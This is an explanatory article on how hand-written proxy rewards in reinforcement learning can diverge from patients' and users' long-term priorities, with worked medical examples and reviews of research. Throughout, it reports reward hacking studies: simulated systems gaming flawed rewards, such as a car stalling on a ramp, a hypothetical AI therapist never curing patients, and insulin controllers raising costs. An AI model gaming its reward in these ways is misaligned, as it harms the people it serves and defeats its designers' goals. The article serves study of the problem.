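# Short-term proxy rewards and the long-term priorities of patients and users

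## What a heuristic reward is and how it can miss a person's priorities

A heuristic reward is a scoring formula that engineers write by hand, using rules of thumb, to stand in for a goal they cannot easily measure. Computer systems that choose treatments, posts or replies often learn by raising their total score under such a formula. The formula usually counts early results, such as a blood test, a click or a thumbs-up. The patient or user may care more about the following months and years, and a system can raise its early score in ways that make those later outcomes worse.

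Consider a 67-year-old man with kidney failure who goes to a clinic for dialysis. Like almost everyone in his position, he has anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. His doctors treat it with iron and with drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. Suppose that software recommends each dose and gets a higher score the closer his haemoglobin is to 11 grams per decilitre at the next blood test. Some real products also target this number. *Health-economic evaluation of an AI-powered decision support system for anemia management* (Gandjour, Apel and colleagues, 2025) describes the Anemia Control Model, a certified device that recommends doses with a target of about 11 and leaves the decision to the doctor.

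The man may have other priorities, such as having the energy to get through a day, spending fewer nights in hospital, or living longer. The target is still based on long-term evidence. Pushing haemoglobin higher with these drugs raises the risk of death, stroke and heart attack, so guidelines keep patients well below the normal range. Software that hits the target may therefore serve him well, but the blood test alone cannot show whether it does.

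### The terms

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system looks for the actions that bring the most reward over time. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. In the dialysis example, the state is the information the software has about the patient when it must decide: recent haemoglobin readings, iron levels and earlier doses. The action is the dose, and a policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is the number that follows a step, and the reward function is the formula that produces it. Some formulas give an intermediate reward at each step, as this one does at every blood test. Others give a single terminal reward at the end, for instance for survival.

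A proxy reward stands in for a goal that is hard to measure or write down. A heuristic reward is a proxy reward that someone wrote by hand, choosing the weights by judgement.

Training raises the total of the rewards, and two settings decide what goes into that total. The horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action count at all. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. With a reward of r₀ now, r₁ after one step, and so on up to a horizon of n steps, the discounted total (the "return") is:

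G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ

With γ at 1, every step up to the horizon counts alike. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts.

### Why designers settle for a stand-in

Scoring the dialysis software on how long its patients live would mean waiting years for each score, and deaths are rare in the data even among people with chronic illness. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a proposal for managing chronic disease, puts the rate at about 0.01 events per patient-year for a reward that registers only deaths, or one for every hundred patients a clinic follows for a year. A reward for bringing the disease under control yields about 0.2, and rewarding three successive milestones multiplies that by five to ten. Rare events make learning hard because, when dozens of decisions precede a single score, the system has little evidence of which ones led to it. As Riachi and colleagues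 point out, it then needs many more patient histories to learn from.

Late outcomes also depend on much besides treatment. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a review of reinforcement learning in health care, notes that death within 90 days and readmission to hospital vary with a patient's social and economic circumstances. *medR* (2026), which proposes a way to automate reward design for hospital treatment, argues that a system penalised for a patient's death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilising and discharging people is a mistake. On this view, a short window is the fairer test because the policy is judged only on what it could control.

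A heuristic reward can also miss outcomes that nobody recorded. The two observational studies behind the economic case for the Anemia Control Model tracked hospital stays and deaths but collected no data on quality of life, so Gandjour and colleagues had to take a quality-of-life value for dialysis patients from other research. Similarly, a recommender system might be meant to improve its users' well-being, but its engineers can only count clicks and viewing time.

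For these reasons, people write down what they think good behaviour looks like and reward that. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and found that 13 used rewards that hint at how to drive well, such as rewards for keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. Adding rewards for progress so that a system learns faster is called reward shaping. It can help, but it is easy to find situations where these hints are wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a driver from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Eight of the research teams told the reviewers how they had arrived at their formulas, and all eight had adjusted the weights or the terms by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

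### Wrong quantity, short window, wrong weights

A reward can measure the wrong quantity. Some health-care risk scores have used a patient's costs to estimate the patient's needs, and a traffic controller may earn reward for average speed when commuters want short journeys.

A heuristic reward can measure outcomes over too short a period. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn that rewarding only blood-pressure targets may lead to excessive doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and to long-term harm as a result. Similarly, a video service may count how much a viewer watches tonight but not whether they cancel their subscription months later.

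A heuristic reward can also include the right factors but weight them wrongly. An insulin controller's reward may give too little weight to the price of insulin when the patient pays for it, and a self-driving car's reward may give so much credit for distance covered that a collision barely lowers the total.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, divide flawed rewards in nearly the same way, into ontological, scope and misweighting errors. Their scope errors include measuring too small an area as well as too short a time. They built nine flawed rewards into simulators and trained systems on each. In the traffic case, a car under the system's control had to merge from a ramp onto a highway. Small neural networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the more numerous cars on the highway from slowing down.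 This raised the average speed, but it also lengthened the average commute because the car on the ramp never reached its destination. Training reduced performance on the true objective in five of the nine cases and did not harm it in the other four.

Weights are harder to judge by eye, so Knox and colleagues suggest comparing the totals for two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way. For nine published driving rewards, they calculated the scores for a trip that ends in a crash halfway and for a car that stays parked. Seven gave the crash the higher total. They also calculated how rare crashes would have to be before driving outscored staying parked. None of the nine formulas required crashes to be as rare as their rough estimate for a drunk driver of 16 or 17, although one formula came from work on a racing video game, where real-world safety is not the standard.

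Everyone agrees on how to rank a crash, but they may not agree on how to rank the outcomes of insulin treatment. In one of their simulations, Pan and colleagues rewarded an insulin controller for reducing the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, then judged it by the expected cost of treatment, which a patient short of money might care about. They priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. The larger networks lowered the risk but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same kind of glucose simulator, but treats saving money as the flawed reward and health risk as the true objective. The two papers rest on different assumptions about what the patient wants, and more simulation can't show which is right. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning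 in Healthcare*, therefore asks researchers to vary the weights as a main part of their analysis. If small changes produce very different policies, the study has found a problem with its specification rather than a best policy.

### One drug, five totals

The window and the discount can change what a system recommends even when the facts stay the same. For example, a hypothetical drug brings relief worth +5 now and fatigue worth −1 in each of the next 12 months. Going without it scores 0, so a system that maximises the total recommends the drug whenever the drug's total is above zero.

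| How the consequences count | Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 months, no discount | −7 | no drug |
| All 12 months, discount of 3% a year | about −6.8 | no drug |
| All 12 months, monthly factor of 0.9 | about −1.5 | no drug |
| All 12 months, monthly factor of 0.7 | about +2.7 | drug |
| First 3 months only, no discount | +2 | drug |

With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the bad months add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, about 6.5 in total, which is more than the initial benefit of 5. With a factor of 0.7, they add up to only 2.3, because the sixth month counts for 12% of its undiscounted value and the twelfth for about 1%. The recommendation changes in favour of the drug when the factor falls below roughly 0.855. With no discount, any window shorter than five months also favours the drug.

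The 3% annual discount rate comes from the economic evaluation of the dialysis software, where it reflects a judgment about how much the future should matter. In reinforcement learning, the discount factor is often chosen for a different reason. Knox and colleagues note that nearly all the driving papers discounted future rewards because doing so helps the learning algorithm, although the usual advice for a task with a definite end, such as a drive, is to state the goal without a discount. The effect of the factor also depends on the length of a step. A system that acts every four hours takes about 180 steps a month, so with a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a month away counts for about 0.16 of its full value (0.99 to the power of 180). With that setting, the drug scores +4.8.

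A short count may still be right. A man who expects to live three months will get the +5 and only three of the bad months, so his total is +2. Another patient might mind the fatigue less, at −0.4 a month, and have a total of +0.2 over the full year. The problem arises when someone chooses a setting for convenience and it determines the result for a patient who would have counted differently.

### Bad rewards and exploited errors

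In the cases so far, the formula was a poor guide to what people wanted. A system can also fail when its goal is sound but the measurement is faulty. Riachi and colleagues imagine a system that treats infections and also decides which tests to order. It loses points for bad results, so it may stop recommending regular blood tests and never receive the evidence that an infection is getting worse. *Repairing Reward Functions* includes among its tests a standard toy problem in which a gardening system can set its sprinkler so that dry tomatoes look watered.

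We can tell an exploited measurement error from a bad reward by asking what would happen if the measurement were perfect. The dry tomatoes would earn no reward, and the untreated infection would show. The insulin controller would still save money, because its costs were real. Better sensors, or tests that the system cannot skip, address an exploited error, but a bad reward requires someone to decide again what to count.

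Many writers call both failures "reward hacking". Knox and colleagues object that the phrase unfairly blames the system for correctly optimising a flawed formula. Their objection is fair for most conflicts between short-term rewards and long-term priorities, where the click or the blood pressure is genuine.

### Which systems act on people now

Much of the research on learned treatment policies concerns intensive care, but very little of it has been put into practice. Researchers mostly rely on off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how a new policy would have done without trying it on patients. *Does Reinforcement Learning Improve Outcomes for Critically Ill Patients?* (Otten, Jagesar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers published up to March 2022. All reported that the learned policy beat the clinicians, but they tested it only on past records, and none showed that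 patients had done better. *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit* (Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues, 2025) covered more kinds of AI and found 1,263 new studies between 2020 and 2024, 40 of them on reinforcement learning. Only 2% of the 1,263 reached clinical integration, and none reached full implementation. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) found just ten randomized trials of AI or other computerized decision support in adult units by November 2025. Eight improved some measure of the care process, and two reduced deaths.

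One exception outside intensive care is *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which tested a learned insulin policy on 16 hospital patients. Their average daily blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre. The trial had no comparison group, and glucose was both the reward and the main result, so it cannot show whether the policy prevents the long-term complications that patients with diabetes fear.

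Other systems are already in use. *Transforming nephrology through artificial intelligence*, a review of AI in kidney medicine, reports that the Anemia Control Model has run in more than 100 dialysis centres since 2013. Social media feeds and chatbots choose what people see and read. Insurers use predictors, which need not learn from rewards. They forecast a number such as cost, and the forecast helps decide who gets care, so the choice of number matters as much as the choice of reward. Health apps that prompt people to exercise or take their medicine are a partial exception to the shortage of trials, since researchers can safely randomize a text message. But Zhao notes that these trials often measure the immediate response to a prompt and don't show whether health improves in the long term.

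## Mathematical results and simulated patients

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model, small enough to solve by hand, to show exactly how a reward for progress can lead a system away from the result its designer wanted. The common state has a reward of 0, a stepping stone has a reward of −1, and the goal beyond it has a large reward, M. In medicine, the stepping stone might be an unpleasant course of treatment and the goal a period of good health.

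At each step the system either stays or tries to move. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε (epsilon). A move from the stepping stone always reaches the goal, and the system always returns from the goal to the common state. The system can stay at the stepping stone indefinitely, losing 1 unit of reward per step. Its score is the average reward per step over unlimited time.

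Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A system that always tries to move spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one at the stepping stone and one at the goal. Each round takes 102 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can earn.

This policy is hard to learn because the system rarely reaches the goal and has to lose a point on the way. A designer might therefore replace the −1 with a bonus of +1 for getting closer. The table shows what each policy earns per step after this change.

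| Chance of leaving the common state | Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | keep moving | about 0.21 | about 0.19 |
| ε = 0.01 | stay at the stepping stone | 1 | −1 |
| ε = 1/15 | keep moving | about 1.24 | about 1.12 |
| ε = 1/15 | stay at the stepping stone | 1 | −1 |

When ε is 0.01, staying at the stepping stone earns almost five times as much proxy reward as pursuing the goal. The true reward falls to −1, the lowest possible average. When ε is 1/15, a round takes only 17 steps, and the same bonus does no harm.

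With a bonus of b, staying earns b per step, while a full round earns b + M over 1/ε + 2 steps. Staying therefore has the higher average reward when b is greater than εM/(1 + ε), a threshold of about 0.20 when ε is 0.01 and 1.25 when ε is 1/15. A designer could test a bonus on patients who recover quickly, find it harmless, and then see it fail on patients who recover slowly. The bonus rewards the wrong quantity, and a longer horizon would not fix this because the average already counts every future step.

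Marklund and colleagues trace the failure to a confusion between reward and value. A state's reward is what it is worth in itself, while its value also includes the rewards it leads to. The stepping stone has a low reward but a high value, because the goal is one move away. They describe the flawed proxy, r̂, as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

The proxy may also differ from this mixture by a positive scale factor or a constant, since neither changes the ranking of policies. In the example with ε = 0.01, the +1 bonus corresponds to a β of about 0.10, and a β of about 0.06 would be enough to trap the system.

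The theorem covers any fixed share of value, however small. The policy that maximises the proxy stays at the stepping stone for ever whenever ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a β of 0.1, that means an ε below 0.033 and an M above 900, although in the example the failure can begin at a much smaller M.

The theorem applies only to the three-state model, but the authors identify two conditions that they expect to make other tasks vulnerable:

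- Some states offer high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
- Other states offer high value and the system can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

The video game Montezuma's Revenge meets both conditions. A player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, and finishing the level ends the game. Systems trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

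### Rewards learned from people's choices

The reward in that game came from people's choices, and the same confusion can arise even when no one writes a bonus into the reward. In a common method, people compare two short clips of behaviour and pick the better one. An algorithm then searches for a reward function that gives the chosen clips higher total reward. But people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. For example, someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy.

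Marklund and colleagues prove that an algorithm that assumes people judge clips only by reward can learn value instead. Suppose two clips start in the same state and last one step. The starting reward is the same for both, so a person who looks ahead chooses according to the difference in value between the two end states. The algorithm records this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The proof also assumes that choices follow a particular formula, in which a larger difference makes the better clip more likely to be chosen.

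In the three-state model, a system trained on this learned reward stays at the stepping stone for every ε between 0 and 1, as long as M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 1/15, that bound is about 1.08. With the same ε and M at 20, the handwritten bonus was harmless, but the learned reward causes the failure. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause it.

The paper applies this to a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a patient faces a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as handwashing, and resists the compulsion for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose the system is trained with a reward, learned from therapists' transcripts, for each short success. A cured patient stops coming, so the rewards stop too. The system may then get the most reward by repeating short exercises without ever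 building up to the longer ones that would cure the patient.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a well-meaning company would notice this and fix it, but the system might then stall at another intermediate goal. They also concede that real learned rewards are unlikely to match their exact definition of a mixture. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) describe a possible remedy, in which the algorithm learns reward and value as separate functions and scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. This addresses the cause directly, but Marklund and colleagues warn that separating the two perfectly may be too difficult, and their theorem shows that even a small amount of value left in the learned reward can matter.

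### Rewarding progress without changing the best policy

Designers can reward progress safely if they also take the reward back when progress is undone. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates what can go wrong otherwise with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 3 points for each step in the right direction makes a step forward worth +2 and a step back worth −1. The bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so it can score higher by circling than by reaching the goal. The example is based on a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

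Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an additional reward of:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the bicycle example, which has no discount, a step back now loses the 3 points that a step forward gained. Going forward and back loses 2 points in total, as it did before shaping.

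The proof adds up the additional rewards along a whole path. Suppose that the path runs through states s₀, s₁, and so on to sₙ, and that G is its discounted total before shaping. The total after shaping is:

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the next subtracts it. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every other potential in the middle of the path, which leaves:

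G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + γⁿΦ(sₙ)

The starting state is the same whatever the system does, so Φ(s₀) lowers every policy's total equally. If the final potential is zero, shaping makes no other change to the totals, and the best policy remains the best.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows what can happen if the potential at the end of an episode isn't zero. In its example, a system chooses between an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping makes the worse ending score higher whenever the discount factor, γ, is above about 0.1. The same problem can arise when a designer stops counting rewards after a fixed number of steps, because the final potential then depends on the state the system is in at that point. This matters for shaping terms in sepsis rewards, since a patient's record can end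 in death or discharge. In a task that never ends, the discounted potential shrinks toward zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

This kind of shaping would also fix the three-state model. If the stepping stone has a potential of 2 and the other states have a potential of 0, with no discount, the system gains 2 points when it arrives at the stepping stone and loses them when it leaves. Staying there still earns −1 per step, so the best policy is to move on to the goal.

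The value function causes many problems as a reward, but it is an ideal potential. Klassen notes that learning is easy when the potential equals each state's value under the best policy, because the system no longer has to look ahead. A rough estimate of value can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the task. But their guarantee does not correct a flawed base reward. If the base reward for a dialysis system counts haemoglobin but not fatigue, potential-based shaping will help the system find the best policy for haemoglobin sooner.

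### Leaving out part of what matters

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of incomplete reward. In the model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The system's reward counts only some of these attributes.

Their example is a social media feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. The person's utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. For illustration, suppose the feed starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being.

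| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | about 7.1 | 0 | about 14.1 | about 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, but utility rises and then falls below its starting level. An evaluation that stopped midway would correctly show that the reward had helped up to that point.

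They prove that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could give up a little more of it to raise an attribute that earns reward. The gains may outweigh these losses, but the process becomes harmful when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility for the resources it uses, and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under some further technical conditions, utility then eventually drops below any level chosen in advance, whichever attributes the designer left out.

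The proof assumes that the system keeps optimising without limit. A maximum dose or a doctor's veto could stop a medical system early, and the theorem does not establish whether the patient would be better or worse off at that point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to make the system hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. This is difficult because the designer may not know which attributes were omitted. The other is to update the reward regularly to include whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the changes between updates are small and the system does not waste resources. If the system can destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

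### When the marker improves and the patient does worse

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem in drug trials. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of survival. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with better health, yet the treatment harms patients overall.

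Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways this can happen. The treatment may do harm through a route that doesn't involve the marker. Something unmeasured may affect both the marker and the outcome. Or the marker may improve in some patients while the health benefit goes to others. Randomizing the treatment does not rule these out, because the trial does not randomize the marker.

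*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) gives a numerical example, taken from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, about drugs for irregular heartbeat, a field in which real trials have shown the paradox. The marker is a steady heart rhythm, and the drug affects survival only through the rhythm. The table applies the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients. For 300 of them, survival depends heavily on the rhythm, and the drug makes the rhythm worse. For the other 700, the drug nearly always steadies the rhythm, but most would survive anyway.

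| Patients | Steady rhythm without drug | Steady rhythm with drug | Survivors without drug | Survivors with drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 who depend on the rhythm | 294 | 237 | 288 | 232 |
| 700 who mostly survive anyway | 14 | 693 | 686 | 693 |
| All 1,000 | 308 | 930 | 974 | 925 |

The drug triples the number of patients with a steady rhythm, but 49 more people die. A steady rhythm still helps patients survive. If doctors could give everyone a steady rhythm directly, 987 would live, compared with 686 if nobody had one.

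A system rewarded for steady rhythms would give the drug to all 1,000 patients if it could not tell the groups apart. If it could, the same reward would lead it to treat only the 700. That would produce 987 steady rhythms and 981 survivors, more than treating everyone or treating no one. In this example, better information about patients fixes the problem without a change to the reward. Better information would not be enough if the drug also did harm in another way.

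*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Patients with a better marker must have better outcomes, the treatment must improve the marker across its whole range, and treated patients must do better than untreated patients with the same marker reading. The heart example fails the last condition. Among patients whose rhythm stays irregular, 97% survive without the drug and only 10% with it, because most of those left in the treated group depend on their rhythm. Checking that condition requires survival data from treated patients, which the marker was meant to replace.

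Yin and colleagues derived a test that needs less information. It uses marker and outcome data from earlier patients on the standard treatment, marker data from the new trial, and an estimate of how strongly the marker affects the outcome. In the heart example, the test can rule out the paradox only if a steady rhythm raises the chance of survival by more than 37 percentage points, but the increase is 30 points. The simplest version of the test assumes that the drug acts only through the marker.

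A treatment could also pass every test of its average effect and still harm some people. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) describes work by Ma and colleagues that sets bounds on the share of individuals for whom a good marker result could hide harm.

### Simulated diabetes and a simulated epidemic

Simulations let researchers train a system on one reward and measure the result by another without endangering real patients. For the insulin controller described in the previous section, Pan and colleagues used a simulator of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes that extends a model approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the controller sets the insulin dose based on the past four hours of readings and doses.

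The proxy was the risk of low blood sugar, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, which rose with the larger networks. At the prices the researchers used, preventing one emergency visit would save enough to buy about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger networks must have used much more insulin for each visit they prevented. A patient with good insurance might accept the extra insulin in exchange for fewer emergency visits.

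The epidemic simulator models the spread of COVID-19 in a population based on Austin, Texas. Each day, the system receives test results but not the true number of infections, and it can raise, lower or keep the level of restrictions on a five-stage scale. The proxy reward combines infections, which represent public health, with the severity of social distancing, which represents the economy. The true reward also includes political cost.

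Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell sharply once the networks passed a certain size. The researchers suggest that people may resent strict rules when they see few signs of illness. Judged only on health and the economy, the larger networks did better. Whether they failed depends on how much a government should care about its popularity during an epidemic. Another flawed reward for the same task gave too little weight to health but did no measurable harm.

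Pan and colleagues also checked whether their proxies had been poor guides from the start. Most proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, even in systems where training on the proxy had reduced the true reward. The bad policies were also hard to detect. The researchers built three detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On the epidemic task, the detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 45%, 60% and 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

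*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy that represents ordinary behaviour. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation can break down because training leads the system into situations that were rare under the base policy.

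They tested the definition on several tasks, including the same two health simulations. In the glucose simulation, they reversed the roles Pan's team had chosen, so the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin. In the epidemic simulation, the proxy again left out political cost. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, and numbers closer to zero are better.

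| Policy | Glucose (thousands) | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 | −29.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty on changed actions | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| Trained on the proxy, with the best penalty on changed situations | −47.6 | −10.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 |

Both penalties keep a policy close to the base policy. The penalty on changed actions compares the policies' choices in each state, and it gave almost no improvement over the base policy. The other compares how often each policy reaches particular states or state-action pairs. It achieved about 86% of the possible improvement on the glucose task, but only about 21% on the epidemic task.

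In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks much like the base policy when compared dose by dose, and a doctor who approved each dose separately might see nothing wrong. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose ends far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve. The calculation measures gains in standard deviations under the base policy. It uses r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and D, a statistical measure of how far the new policy's states and actions have moved from the old ones (the chi-squared divergence):

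true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)D)] / r

With r at 0.8, D at 0.25 and a proxy gain of 0.5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.25. If D grows to 1, this lower bound falls to −0.125, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. A short-term reward can therefore be reliable for modest changes to existing practice but unreliable for large ones. In practice, r is hard to know because it depends on the true reward. The table also somewhat overstates how well the penalties work, because the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward.

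More recent papers examine when a flawed reward leads to serious harm. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out a weakness in an earlier definition, under which a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. A hackable proxy can still produce a policy that does a lot of good. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can usually fix them. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces useful results.

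### From simulated patients to real ones

We can't learn what a patient wants from any of these models. The two insulin studies used opposite true rewards, and a patient who cares about health and money, as most people do, might reject both rewards.

A simulated patient also has only the problems that someone programmed. The glucose simulator produces glucose levels, from which researchers can calculate risks and costs. It does not simulate fear of a low at night or tiredness from being woken by an alarm. The score could include complications that develop over decades only if another formula linked them to glucose, and that formula might be wrong.

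The experiments don't show how often real medical rewards fail. Pan's team designed all nine of their proxies to be flawed, so the share that reduced the true reward, five of nine, is not an estimate of the failure rate in hospitals. Real doctors may override a recommendation, and real patients may skip doses or change their minds about what matters. These reactions could prevent some of the failures seen in the simulations and cause others that did not appear there.

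The three-state model has a similar gap. A designer can use its threshold to work out exactly how large a bonus is safe, but only if they know ε and M. For a real treatment, the designer would have to estimate ε from data on how often patients reach the goal, and M by asking patients how much reaching it is worth.

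## How reward functions for intensive-care treatment are written

Researchers who write rewards for real hospital patients have often started with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, patients need drugs called vasopressors as well as fluids from a drip to maintain their blood pressure, and more than 40% die in hospital. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety, describes the traditional treatment, in which doctors aim for an average arterial pressure above 65 mm Hg. They give fluids until the patient stops improving, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram adult. If the shock continues, they add vasopressors.

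Doctors still disagree about the right balance between the two. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that giving fluids aggressively can restore blood pressure but raises the risk of kidney failure or fluid in the lungs. Anyone writing a reward for this task therefore has to weigh an early gain against a later harm.

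### A choice of 25 doses every four hours

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017), Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used the records of 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays. They divided each record into four-hour steps, starting up to 24 hours before the diagnosis and ending 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, which gives at most 18 steps. The state at each step consists of 48 facts about the patient, such as age, heart rate and blood test results.

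Each action sets the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose for the next four hours. Both have five levels, which makes 25 combinations. The lowest level is no treatment, and the other four divide the doses that doctors gave into quarters, from smallest to largest. The policy does not choose antibiotics or decide when to use a ventilator. Riachi and colleagues explain that a larger set of actions would need more records to learn from.

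### Survival alone

The AI Clinician, a system that researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, has the simplest reward. According to Riachi and colleagues, it receives +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after the onset of sepsis and −100 if the patient has died, with a discount factor of 0.99.

This reward covers 90 days, but the system makes decisions on only a few of them. The reward comes at the end of the treatment record, so the discount applies only to the steps in that record. At the first decision in an 18-step record, the final reward is worth about 84% of its full value (0.99 to the power of 17).

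Riachi and colleagues consider a reward based on 90-day survival less prone to error than one based on organ-failure scores. It can still leave out things that patients care about. A patient who is at home on day 90 counts the same as one who is still in hospital, and a patient who dies on day 91 counts as a survivor. The reward also gives no credit for a shorter stay or a cheaper treatment. Like any late reward, it requires more records for learning and makes estimates of how well a new policy would do less precise.

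### Physiology at every step

A second design scores the patient's condition throughout treatment. Most sepsis versions use the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. Each adds 0 to 4 points, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score is worse.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, used SOFA to train policies for dosing heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients who developed sepsis after surgery. The reward for each four-hour step is the old SOFA score minus the new one, so a 2-point improvement gives a reward of +2. If the patient dies after a step, the reward for that step is −15.

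They also found the ordinary score too crude for this purpose. Platelet counts of 149 and 102 both add 1 point, while a count of 99 adds 2. A patient whose count falls from 149 to 102 therefore loses no reward, but one whose count falls from 102 to 99 loses a whole point. They replaced the steps with smooth curves to fix this.

Even with smoothing, starting a treatment can lower the reward before the treatment has had time to help or harm the patient. The circulation part of SOFA is based on doses of vasopressors such as norepinephrine as well as blood pressure, so starting one of these drugs can raise the SOFA score immediately.

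A designer also has to choose between rewarding changes in the score and rewarding its level. Suppose two patients improve from a SOFA score of 10 to a score of 4, one in a day and the other in three days. With no discount, a reward for changes gives both patients +6. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated patients for testing treatment policies, instead adds up a smoothed SOFA measure over the whole treatment period, with a penalty for vasopressor use. This gives a higher total reward for the patient who recovers faster.

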